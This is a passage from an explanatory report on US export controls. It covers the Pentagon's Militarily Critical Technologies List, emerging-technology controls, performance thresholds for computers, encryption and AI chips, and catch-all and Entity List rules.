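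The Bucy tests also did not suit a list. Whether a grinder is a keystone depends on what else the buyer's factory contains, and whether an advance is revolutionary depends on what the buyer's engineers can already do. But a list has to describe the grinder itself. If officials cannot record that a machine matters to one factory and not to another, the cautious choice is to list it for everyone.

### How the MCTL related to the Commerce list

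The Pentagon first published the MCTL in 1980. It came in public and restricted versions, and by the 2000s it was divided into 20 sections. The sections consisted of datasheets, each of which described a technology and gave the technical values at which it became militarily critical. *Protecting Defense Technologies* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted more than 500 datasheets. Nearly 80 covered lasers, optics and sensors, and three covered ground systems. The Pentagon's inspector general gave a figure of 680 documents for the list at full operation.

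The MCTL was the Pentagon's advice on what to control. The 1979 act called for its prompt integration into the Commerce Control List (CCL), but an exporter needed a license only if the CCL or another regulation required one. Critics often assumed that everything on the MCTL was under export control. For example, *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls*, an article about a National Academies study, stated that American controls prohibited the export of any technology on it. That would have been wrong even of the CCL, since an exporter might still get a license for an item on that list. A Senate proposal in 1983 would have expressly allowed Commerce to require licenses for anything on the MCTL, which would have been unnecessary if the list had already had this effect.

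The mistake is understandable, because the MCTL could matter without having legal force. The Department of Defense's *Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL)* (1998) describes it as a technical basis for American proposals to the international control regimes, and as a reference for reviewing technology transfers and deciding which papers to release. In practice, export officials seem to have used it much less than this suggests, so there is little evidence that the MCTL itself did much to lengthen the CCL. The Bucy approach more clearly failed to shorten the CCL, which its designers had intended it to do.

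### How the working groups chose

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research center, organized the work under contract. At full strength, the 20 working groups had about 500 members in total, from government, industry and universities. Each group started from the latest edition, added or removed technologies, and tried to agree on which were critical and at what technical level.

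The expert groups had no common definition of "critical." GAO's *Defense Technologies* (2006) found that one chair defined the word for the group, while others let each member decide what it meant. Participation was voluntary, and some of the experts chosen declined or had little time for it.

Reviewers elsewhere in the Pentagon were supposed to catch mistakes. GAO interviewed 19 of the 20 responsible offices. Eight said they lacked the expertise to judge whether the list was complete or accurate, and five received the updates but did not comment on them. Nobody told the reviewers what had changed since the last edition. If an office did not reply within 30 days, the program's managers assumed it agreed, and they took the small number of comments as a sign that the process was working well.

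### What the audits found

By 2006 the MCTL was badly out of date. Nine of its 20 sections had not changed since 1996, although the goal was to update every section at least every four years. The head of the electronics group acknowledged that some microprocessors were still listed as critical even though Commerce no longer controlled them. In 1996 the Air Force had told its staff not to use the list for export decisions and to treat it as a kind of dictionary.

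The Pentagon responded by doubling the program's budget to $4 million a year, and in 2009 it updated 15 sections. Then it cut the budget to about $1.5 million and stopped the updates in 2011. Officials also withdrew the public version so that nobody would rely on it. When GAO returned to the subject in 2013, Commerce and State Department officials said the suspension had not impeded their licensing work. The Pentagon office that reviews export applications preferred to ask its own 50 engineers and their contacts.

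Lack of money helps explain why the list was old, but not why it was broad. Commerce officials were already complaining in 1982, when the list was two years old, that it was not specific enough for licensing decisions. *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a National Academies panel report from the same year, made a similar criticism and recommended "a drastic streamlining" of the MCTL to concentrate on truly critical technologies.

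The MCTL's breadth was not a problem for some uses. The Defense Security Service, which tracked foreign attempts to steal American technology, needed only general categories for sorting its cases. A Pentagon database used the list's headings to group the technologies in different weapons programs. These were reasonable uses for a catalog, but they required much less precision than deciding whether a company may ship a particular laser.

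The DoD Office of Inspector General (2016), the Pentagon's internal auditor, judged the Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL) "ineffective." Congress had created the MCTL to guide the Commerce Control List (CCL), but by then the Pentagon was relying on the CCL and the US Munitions List instead, which it considered better references after recent reforms. In 2015 the Pentagon had asked to drop the legal duty to maintain the MCTL, but Commerce opposed the request because it could complicate the yearly renewal of the 1979 export law. The duty ended when Congress replaced that law in 2018.

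### Why experts name whole fields

The experts who wrote the MCTL knew their subjects, but the question they had to answer tends to produce a long, unhelpful list. An optics expert who is asked whether lasers are critical to modern weapons has to say yes. That answer is little help in deciding whether controlling a particular laser would weaken an adversary.

The experts also had little reason to leave things out. A working group might be blamed if a technology it omitted later appeared in a foreign weapon, but it did not pay for the sales lost when it included too much. Starting from the previous edition probably made this worse, since a technology could stay on the list just because no one argued for removing it.

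The Pentagon's other lists varied widely in length, probably in large part because the experts were given different instructions. A series of studies of the defense industry, completed in 2005, used a different definition and named more than 1,400 critical technologies. The office that reviews export applications kept a top-ten list of emerging technologies. Experts have to rank technologies when they can name only ten, but an open question lets them include everything that passes some minimum.

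The need for secrecy makes it harder to write a precise list. Pentagon officials who protect weapons from tampering told GAO that the MCTL needed more specific technical values to be fully useful, but that adding them would mean classifying the list. A precise value may reveal to an adversary exactly where the American advantage lies. A vague description avoids this problem, but it covers more civilian products and gives exporters less help.

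Know-how is also harder to measure than a product. The entry for a milling machine can specify its repeatability in micrometers. An engineer's knowledge of why a process fails has no similar unit, so list authors tend to name the process or field instead. The CCL partly solves this by tying many of its know-how entries to products with thresholds, but then the know-how controls can be no narrower than the product controls.

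A former Pentagon official later asked a National Academies committee for advice on the MCTL, and the committee tried to bring discipline to the list. The first rule in *Principles to Underpin the Militarily Critical Technologies List (MCTL)* is to "justify and limit each restriction." This would have put the burden of proof on whoever wanted an item listed, whereas the working groups had needed only to agree that the item was important.

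### The 2018 search for emerging technologies

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 started a similar search. Its section 1758, codified as *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, orders several agencies to keep looking for such technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States" and that existing rules don't already cover. The law defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational," and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes in *BIS Looks to Ease Path to Export Controls on Critical Technologies* that the law doesn't explain how to tell them apart either.

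On November 19, 2018, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a notice asking the public to help identify and define emerging technologies for export control. Crowell & Moring's *Identifying and Defining "Emerging Technologies" Subject to Control for Export* (2018) summarizes the notice, which gave 14 broad categories as examples, including biotechnology, artificial intelligence, quantum information, robotics, advanced materials and logistics technology. Controlling any of these categories as a whole would have affected a large part of American industry and research.

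BIS did nothing of the kind. Its running tally, on the page for BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*, shows 46 controls that it adopted under section 1758 together with other countries:

| Published | Controls | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | 5 | Microwave transistors, software that restores chips after an electromagnetic pulse, post-quantum encryption, deep-sea acoustic equipment, spacecraft and launch vehicles |
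| June 2020 | 25 | 24 precursor chemicals, single-use chambers for growing biological material |
| October 2020 | 6 | Software for chipmaking masks, wafer-polishing know-how, tools for extracting data from locked devices, police monitoring software, sub-orbital craft, a note on machine tools |
| October 2021 | 1 | Software for DNA synthesizers |
| August 2022 | 4 | Two materials for chip wafers, software for designing advanced transistors, a type of engine technology |
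| January 2023 | 4 | Four marine toxins |
| December 2024 | 1 | Machines that make peptides automatically |

Most of these are narrow. The control on DNA synthesizers, for example, applies only to software that can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data. The tally also makes the program look larger than it is, because BIS counts each chemical and toxin separately, and these make up 28 of the 46. The machine-tool item is a note to 2B001, the entry for the most precise milling machines, instructing exporters to check a machine that both cuts metal and prints it in 3D against every entry that might apply. The note may be a sensible clarification, but it doesn't identify an emerging technology.

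BIS acted alone once, in January 2020, when it controlled software for training neural networks to analyze satellite images and similar data. It renewed this temporary control twice while the United States sought agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Not all the other members agreed, and the control expired in January 2023.

The need for international agreement probably explains much of the difference from the MCTL. All 46 surviving controls went through the Wassenaar Arrangement or the Australia Group, whose members must consider their own exporters. BIS also had to write rules that companies could apply to shipments, with a classification number for each item. The MCTL's working groups could call a technology critical without requiring anyone to apply for a license.

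Critics of the narrow approach thought BIS was moving too slowly. In May 2022, BIS proposed controls on the four marine toxins and announced that it would no longer classify each technology as emerging or foundational, according to Torres Trade Law's *BIS's New Approach to Identifying "Emerging and Foundational Technologies"* (2022). This removed a distinction that had no practical consequences, but it did not settle what makes a technology essential to national security.

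The short tally is also a poor guide to how far controls on new technology have spread, because BIS has used other routes for some of its most important restrictions. The tally omits a rule on quantum computers, chipmaking tools and metal 3D printing, described in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies*. It also omits the controls on AI chips, which BIS extended in November 2026 to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

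The government still publishes lists of whole fields of technology. A White House strategy of August 2026 names 14 critical and emerging technologies, including biotechnology, semiconductors, nuclear energy, and communications and networking. BIS describes the list on its page as narrower than everything important to national security, but probably few high-technology companies work outside all 14 fields. The list does not by itself impose any license requirements.

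BIS may soon add to the controls. On June 4, 2026, the White House received its draft of an interim final rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it. Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026) quotes the official description, which mentions changes based on section 1758 but does not name any technology. In early December, the last entry in the BIS tally was still the peptide machines of 2024.

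## How do performance thresholds come to catch consumer products?

Many entries on the Commerce Control List (CCL) use a performance threshold to avoid covering a whole field of technology. A chip or computer above the threshold needs a license for export to certain destinations, while a slower one usually does not. This becomes a problem when ordinary customers begin to buy products that exceed the threshold.

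Regulators use performance thresholds because the civilian and military versions of many products are identical. A computer that forecasts the weather could also simulate a nuclear explosion, and officials can't tell from the hardware which it will be used for. Investigating every buyer would be slow, and buyers can lie or change their plans. By contrast, an exporter can look up a machine's speed in a few minutes, and Japanese and American officials who read the same data sheet should get the same answer.

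A threshold works best when weapons designers need far more performance than other customers and the technology changes slowly. In computing, neither condition has held for long.

### How fast a limit ages

Suppose officials set a limit at ten times the performance of the best consumer product, and consumer performance doubles every 18 months. After three doublings, or four and a half years, the best consumer product is eight times as fast as it was at the start. It reaches the limit about six months later. The general formula is:

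time to reach the limit = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ consumer performance at the start)

Here it gives 1.5 × log₂(10), or 1.5 × 3.32, which is about five years.

Because consumer performance grows exponentially, a limit set far above the market lasts less time than its margin suggests. If performance doubles every 18 months, consumer products reach a limit at a hundred times their current performance in about ten years, and a limit 10 percent above it in about two and a half months. These figures are only rough guides, since real products improve in jumps. Officials can also raise the limit, and the history of computer controls in the 1990s is largely about how early or late they did so.

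### The computer limits of the 1990s

The government rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). A higher rating meant more raw speed in theory, but it did not show how fast a machine would run a given program, as GAO's *Export Controls* explained in 1998.

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export any computer rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The department raised the limit to 1,500 MTOPS in 1994. By 2004 most new desktop computers were rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, roughly 30 to 60 times the 1992 limit.

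In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe, Japan and other close partners were in tier 1 and needed no license. Most of Latin America and much of Asia were in tier 2, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 held about 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and had a limit of 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones. Tier 4, which included Iran and North Korea, could get almost nothing.

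The limits for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose quickly after that. Two GAO audits, *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999) and *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), describe much of the reasoning behind the limits.

| Announced | Tier 3 civilian limit (MTOPS) | Machines the limit reflected |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | General trends in computing |
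| July 1999 | 12,300 | Eight-processor computers expected by mid-2000, rated 12,251 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | Processors expected on the mass market within six months |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Eight-processor computers expected in early 2001, rated 26,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Clusters of personal computers |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors |

The limit rose 27-fold in six years, doubling about every 15 months on average. But officials left it unchanged for three and a half years, then raised it five times in two and a half. The new limits also left little room for faster machines. The July 1999 limit was less than half a percent above the machine it was meant to allow, and the August 2000 limit was 8 percent above, or about two months of growth at the rate assumed earlier.

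The government could also raise a limit too far. It based the January 2002 limit on a forecast that 32-processor Itanium servers would soon be widely sold. GAO's *More Thorough Analysis Needed to Justify Changes in High Performance Computer Controls* (2002) found that the administration had not adequately justified the increase. Only one of ten companies GAO surveyed had such a machine, according to IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions*, and Hewlett-Packard, Itanium's biggest backer, had not gone beyond 16 processors. The government had taken much of its evidence from computer companies and their trade associations, which wanted higher limits.

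### The Power Mac G4

Most of these limits applied to servers. The number that caught a home computer was 2,000 MTOPS.

In November 1997 Congress passed a law requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to any tier 3 country. The Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter had to apply for a license. The president could raise the notification level, but the change took effect only 180 days after he had justified it to Congress. If performance doubles every 18 months, computers become about 26 percent faster during that wait. Congress later shortened the wait to 60 days.

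President Clinton reported to Congress in July 1999 that he would raise the notification level to 6,500 MTOPS. In its August 3 rule, the Bureau of Export Administration (1999), as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was then called, had to leave the old level in place until the 180 days were over. Apple released the Power Mac G4 on August 31. GAO's audit rated the 400 MHz model's processor at 2,469 MTOPS, which was above the old level. The 700 MHz AMD Athlon, a processor for ordinary PCs, also exceeded it at 2,130, while Intel's 733 MHz Pentium III was below it at 1,710.

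Apple's Power Mac G4 was a civilian computer that exceeded a performance limit, and it was not on the Munitions List. TechJunkie's *Was Apple's 1999 Power Mac G4 Really Classified as a Weapon?* concludes that the American government never classified it as a weapon, although Apple boasted in its advertising that the government had.

Military buyers in tier 3 needed a license for the G4, but the licensing limit for civilian buyers had already risen to 12,300. A school in Delhi could have bought one if the exporter gave notice and no agency objected, and in January 2000 the notice requirement ended. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* therefore also overstates the restriction when it repeats another common version of the story, that the government banned sales of the G4 in 50 countries.

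Overall, the system seems to have produced far more notices than licenses. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved the export of 4,092 high-performance computers to tier 3 countries, and only 141 of them, or 3.4 percent, needed a license. These figures cover approvals, so they leave out sales that the agencies stopped or the sellers gave up on.

Old limits also took up time that inspectors could have spent on more worrying computers. The 1997 law required officials to visit computers above the notification level after delivery to tier 3 countries. In January 2002 a Commerce official testified that about 700 of these inspections were waiting, some of them for machines no longer advanced enough to be controlled.

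By the mid-2000s, performance thresholds were high enough that the controls mattered little to most sellers. The United States exported $780 million of computers and components to China in 2004. License applications for computer equipment, software and technology for China covered about $35 million that fiscal year.

### Linking small computers together

The rules rated one machine at a time, but buyers could connect many cheap machines into a cluster and divide a calculation among them, a problem that raising the limit could not solve. Commerce's technical advisers reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. The highest limit for tier 3 in 2000 was 28,000 MTOPS, so a buyer could assemble about two and a half times the computing power allowed in a single machine.

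These clusters were easy to find. Clemson University and a research center in India each had one. Another Indian facility, on the Entity List because officials feared it would help weapons programs, advertised a system of linked workstations. Scientists at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, wrote that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security."

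Clusters were an imperfect substitute for supercomputers. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that clusters are easier to build than to run. Without software from a vendor, operators had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. Clusters also work better for calculations that split easily into parts than for those in which processors must constantly exchange results. The controls therefore probably still inconvenienced some weapons designers, but GAO was right that they could no longer keep a given level of computing power out of a country.

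MTOPS was also a poor measure of individual machines. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly it could fetch data from memory. A group of government, industry and academic experts found in 1997 that actual performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. GAO, the Defense Science Board and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, all recommended dropping MTOPS. Its defenders replied that every exporter could at least apply the same measure, and that nobody had a clearly better one.

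In April 2006 the government switched to measuring computers by "adjusted peak performance," under the Federal Register rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). This measure, which the Wassenaar Arrangement had adopted four months earlier, counts only high-precision additions and multiplications. That made it a better guide to scientific computing, but it was still a theoretical speed, and regulators still had to keep raising the threshold.

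### What the computer limits protected

The security case began with real diversions. After the United States refused several sales for nuclear work, Russia reportedly obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the license rules. It installed them at Arzamas-16, the laboratory where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb, and moved them to a commercial computing center only after two years of negotiations. American officials reportedly found a Sun Microsystems computer at a Chinese military research institute in Changsha. A Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold it without a license in 1997, and it was returned to the United States that November. In both cases the rules did not stop the machines from arriving, but they gave Washington grounds to demand their removal.

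How much a computer helps a nuclear program depends on what the program already has. Scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules, so a simple weapon needs no supercomputer. Simulating an explosion well requires data from actual tests, which few countries have. A country with such data can use fast computers to run fewer further tests, or none, and so hide its progress. This was a good reason to worry about Russia and China, but a much weaker reason to worry about most other tier 3 countries.

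Officials found it almost impossible to turn this concern into a performance threshold. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, less than half the rating of a Power Mac G4. A 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments identified 172 military applications run on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS. But engineers tend to use the fastest computer they can afford, so the speed of the machine that runs a program doesn't show how much speed the program needs.

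The administration conceded in 1999 that computers at any performance level could have significant military uses, so it set the limits according to which computers were too common to control. A later rule in the Federal Register (2000) called 28,000 MTOPS a "realistic and enforceable control level" because computers that fast would soon be widely available. GAO complained that nobody had defined "widely available" or "controllable," or worked out what Russia or China could do with the faster machines. The August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 applications.

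A 12,300-MTOPS computer was no less dangerous in August 1999 than in June, so raising the limit made sense only if the old one had stopped working. GAO thought the evidence for that was incomplete, because American companies and their partners still dominated the world market for the larger machines. Keeping a limit after buyers can get around it adds little security, but a government that always raises its limits to match the market never has to decide which military uses it most wants to prevent.

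### Encryption and the length of keys

For encryption, officials limited how strong a product's protection could be. An encryption program scrambles a message with a secret key, and an attacker who knows no shortcut has to try one key after another. Each additional bit of key length doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

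The Second World War had shown how much a government could learn by reading foreign messages, and from 1954 the State Department controlled encryption as a munition. At the time nearly all the customers were military. By the 1960s banks needed encryption for wire transfers, and in the 1970s the government introduced a 56-bit standard for commercial use. Under a 1992 deal between the National Security Agency and a software trade association, companies could export certain products with 40-bit keys after a review of a week or two. Keys of that length gave foreign customers some protection while leaving American intelligence a realistic chance of reading their messages.

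Faster computers undermined this arrangement by making 40-bit keys easier to break. Ordinary customers then needed longer keys, which exceeded the limit. In theory, the 16 additional bits of a 56-bit key offset 16 doublings of computer speed, or 24 years of progress if speed doubles every 18 months, but an attacker can also use many processors at once. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a special-purpose machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

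The limit applied only to exports, but it affected Americans too. Netscape made a web browser with 128-bit keys for the United States and a 40-bit edition for everyone else. The 128-bit edition was so much trouble to get that most users, even in the United States, used the weaker one. The rule was meant to keep foreign messages readable, but it also left many American credit card payments less protected than they could have been.

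The government gave way in stages:

- **1996:** President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the CCL. Companies could export 56-bit products if they promised to add "key recovery," a way for someone other than the user to get the key, by the end of 1998.
- **1999:** Companies could export 56-bit products without key recovery.
- **2000:** The Commerce Department let companies export retail products with keys of any length after a review, and made an exception for publicly available source code.

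Lawsuits, the spread of encryption software abroad and complaints about lost sales contributed to these changes. The loss to intelligence agencies is much harder to judge, because the agencies do not publish what they can read.

Encryption has remained on the list. Mass-market products that use it generally fall under entry 5A992. That entry adds a huge number of everyday devices to the CCL but, like the entries for generators and welders, requires a license for few destinations.

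### The limits on AI chips

In October 2022 BIS restricted exports to China of the chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. It added entry 3A090 to the CCL, whose main measure is now called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can do each second. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Chipmakers usually advertise operations instead of steps, so an exporter can multiply the advertised figure by the bit length without doubling it. The bit length is the number of bits used for each number in the calculation. Including it stops a chip from getting a higher rating just because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. If a chip's rating differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

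The 2022 rule covered a chip only if its rating was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition dealt with the old problem of clusters. Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly share results, so fast links matter almost as much as fast chips. Policymakers had considered controlling network connections for the same reason in the years before 2006, McLoughlin and Fergusson reported, but critics objected that other countries sold them cheaply.

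Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, responded with the A800, which had the same processing speed as its A100 but slower links. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link speed condition, so a TPP of 4,800 was enough for a chip to be controlled. BIS also added limits on performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters, so that companies could not avoid the rule by using larger numbers of small, efficient chips. The new rule controlled the densest data-center chips at a TPP of 1,600 or more.

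The ratings below use Nvidia's published speeds for 16-bit calculations.

| Chip | Trillion operations per second | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | 330.3 | 5,285 | 64 | Not covered | Covered |
| A100 (data center) | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 (data center, for China) | 312 | 4,992 | 400 | Not covered | Covered |
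| H100 (data center) | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | Covered | Covered |

The RTX 4090 is a graphics card for playing video games. Its rating is 330.3 × 16, or about 5,285, which is 10 percent over the limit. The 8-bit figure gives the same rating, because the card does 8-bit calculations twice as fast.

The RTX 4090 came under the controls when BIS removed the condition on link speed to catch the A800. Only that condition had kept the card outside the controls. The aging described earlier does not explain this case, because the RTX 4090, then the best gaming card, was already above the 4,800 threshold when it went on sale five days after BIS published the 2022 rule.

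BIS tried to spare consumer products. The 2023 rule exempted chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centers, as long as their TPP was below 4,800. Sellers could export faster chips of this kind under a license exception, but had to notify BIS before shipping them to China. The RTX 4090 was above the limit, so, like the Power Mac G4, it was a consumer product caught by a performance threshold. Nvidia released a slightly slower card for China, the RTX 4090 D, with a TPP of about 4,700.

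The gaming card has a higher TPP than the A100, the data-center chip that the original limit seemed designed to catch. But TPP, like MTOPS, leaves out memory and connections. The A100 came with up to 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with the gaming card's 24, and its connections were about nine times as fast. Few engineers would prefer the gaming card for training a large model across thousands of chips, though it can be very good for running a smaller model on one chip.

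A published threshold also lets chip designers build products that fall just below it. Nvidia's H20, another chip for China, had a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 at which a much stricter limit on performance density would have applied. The H20 also had plenty of fast memory, which TPP does not measure and which helps a great deal when running AI models. BIS restricted the H20 in 2025 even though it complied with the published limits.

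### The case for controlling AI chips

BIS argues that an adversary could use large amounts of computing power to develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and to carry out cyberattacks and disinformation campaigns. The chips that supply this power also train chatbots and analyze medical scans, so BIS is applying the Cold War argument about dual-use goods to an unusually general tool.

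Limits on chips can make training a leading AI model slower and more expensive even if some chips get through, because training takes thousands of expensive chips. The old limits on encryption lacked this advantage, since a person needs only one copy of a strong encryption program and copies are free. The argument is much weaker for running a finished model, which may take only a few chips, and it doesn't show that 4,800 is the right threshold.

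Chipmakers object that the limits cost them sales in China and encourage Chinese competitors. A more practical objection is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has often changed its policy. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, a BIS rule from January 2026, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for license applications to send certain chips to China and Macau. These chips still needed a license. A threshold determines who has to apply for a license, but officials can make the control much looser or tighter without changing the threshold.

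Applying a threshold also requires knowing a chip's rating. A factory that makes chips to another company's design may not know the rating, or may have only the designer's word for it. BIS therefore has factories presume that advanced logic chips from designers it has not approved are data-center chips above the limit. A processor for a consumer product can fall under this presumption until someone rebuts it. In November 2026 BIS reduced the ways of doing so, depending on where the designer or its parent company is located.

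### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced AI chips worldwide, with terms that varied by group of countries. It would also have controlled some model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and needs to run. Companies and allied governments protested. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

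The formal repeal took another year and a half. During that time, it was unclear whether parts of the rule that restated earlier guidance were still valid, according to law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, and confirmed that it had never enforced it. The repeal removed the entry for model weights from the CCL, but BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its controls on foreign-made AI chips.

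### Renting computing power

The rule that repealed the AI Diffusion Rule also closed a large gap. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could rent time on one in a data center in Malaysia and have only the results sent back. BIS had concluded in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

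The new rule calls AI chips "super intelligence" or "SI" semiconductors because an executive order, Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence, replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in government documents. The chips are the same as before, and the new name does not describe how capable the systems are. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did not write the rule itself. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

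An exporter now needs a license to send advanced AI chips to any data center that it knows will supply a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips at 15,824 each.

Unlike the computer limits of the 1990s, this one applies to the chips' combined performance. Separate data centers count together if their owner has linked them to work as one, so splitting a cluster between two buildings does not avoid the limit. Like any other threshold, it will apply to smaller and smaller customers as chips improve, unless BIS raises it. When chips are twice as fast as the H100, about 380 of them will reach 12 million. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises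 companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on the way linked data centers are added together.

The control also applies if a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centers that were already serving them have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions." BIS will decide applications case by case.

A separate part of the rule requires licenses for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion from these countries higher than normal. Shipments to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports them. If a Brazilian hospital group and an American cloud company ordered the same chip for the same city, only the hospital group's supplier would need a license.

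The limit on remote access does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that online stores and social media companies use to choose what to show each customer. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat, which is plausible, and the exemption spares an ordinary business use that can take a lot of computing power. But a customer can use the same chips to rank videos and, hours later, to train a language model, so a data center applying the exemption has to know what its customers are running as well as how much computing power they rent.

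## Why do household goods and other unlisted items sometimes need a license?

A household refrigerator is an EAR99 item, so an American company can usually export one without a license. But the company needs a license if it knows the buyer will use the refrigerator to store germs for a biological weapons program. It also needs one if the buyer is on the Entity List under an entry that covers all goods. In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a license for any refrigerator going to Russia, whoever the buyer was.

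### Weapons uses and military users

Officials can't list everything that might help someone build a weapon. Iraq bought a good deal of ordinary industrial equipment for its weapons programs in the 1980s. The United States responded in the early 1990s by extending its nuclear catch-all controls to missiles and to chemical and biological weapons.

Under these rules, an exporter needs a license for any item under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction, including EAR99 goods, if it knows the item is meant for such a weapon. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowledge, so a company can't protect itself by avoiding obvious questions. BIS can also tell a company by letter that a particular kind of sale needs a license, as it did in 2025 to restrict Nvidia's H20 chip.

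A separate rule requires licenses for exports to military users, and the items it covers depend on the country. For Russia and Belarus, it covers every item under the Commerce Department's jurisdiction. For China, as of 2025, it covered only certain entries on the Commerce Control List, so a refrigerator for a Chinese army canteen did not need a license under this rule.

Catch-all controls can, in principle, stop harmful sales without restricting other trade, but sellers rarely learn how a foreign factory uses their goods. BIS therefore publishes the names of buyers it distrusts.

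### The Entity List

BIS created the Entity List in February 1997 to name foreign parties linked to the spread of nuclear weapons. It later broadened the grounds for listing to any activity contrary to American national security or foreign policy interests. To list a party, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts," that it is involved in such activity or poses a significant risk of becoming involved, as BIS explained in the Federal Register (2025).

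A committee from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who belongs on the list. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one, so a single department can keep a company on the list even if all the others want to remove it.

Each entry specifies which items need a license and how BIS will review applications. Some entries cover only items on the CCL, and BIS decides those applications case by case. The strictest cover everything under Commerce's jurisdiction and carry a presumption of denial. Certain entries also cover foreign-made goods through the foreign direct product rule. Most license exceptions are unavailable. For a company under one of the strictest entries, thresholds and classification numbers hardly matter, because an American supplier needs a license to sell it a machine tool, a refrigerator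 or a box of paper clips.

A reasonable argument for restricting even ordinary goods sold to a listed company is that BIS can hardly check where a shipment ends up if the company makes missiles in one building and washing machines in another. The argument is much weaker for goods that the company can easily buy elsewhere. The National Foreign Trade Council (2025), which represents American exporters, complained that listing a buyer blocks even EAR99 products and that foreign suppliers, especially of software, quickly take over the business. Its members would benefit from fewer restrictions, but the complaint is plausible for any product with many manufacturers.

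The Entity List had about 3,400 names in September 2025, roughly 1,100 of them Chinese, according to The Sun Malaysia's *US expands export blacklist to include Chinese subsidiaries*. The list doesn't include every company that worries American officials. An interagency panel approved adding more than 100 Chinese companies, including the AI lab DeepSeek and the memory chip maker CXMT, but the Trump administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, as Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

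### Why the Russia controls use tariff codes

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States coordinated its export restrictions with more than 30 other countries. By April, BIS required a license to send Russia anything on the CCL. It also began restricting goods that had never been on the CCL, identifying them by customs tariff code instead of technical description.

The codes come from the Harmonized System, which nearly every trading country uses to classify goods. The first six digits have the same meaning everywhere, so 8418.10 is always a combined refrigerator-freezer. Exporters already have to put a code on their customs declarations, and a customs officer can check it without an engineer's help. Allies with different control lists can use the codes to restrict the same goods. Trade statistics also use the codes, so officials can see whether sales that stop in one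 country reappear in another.

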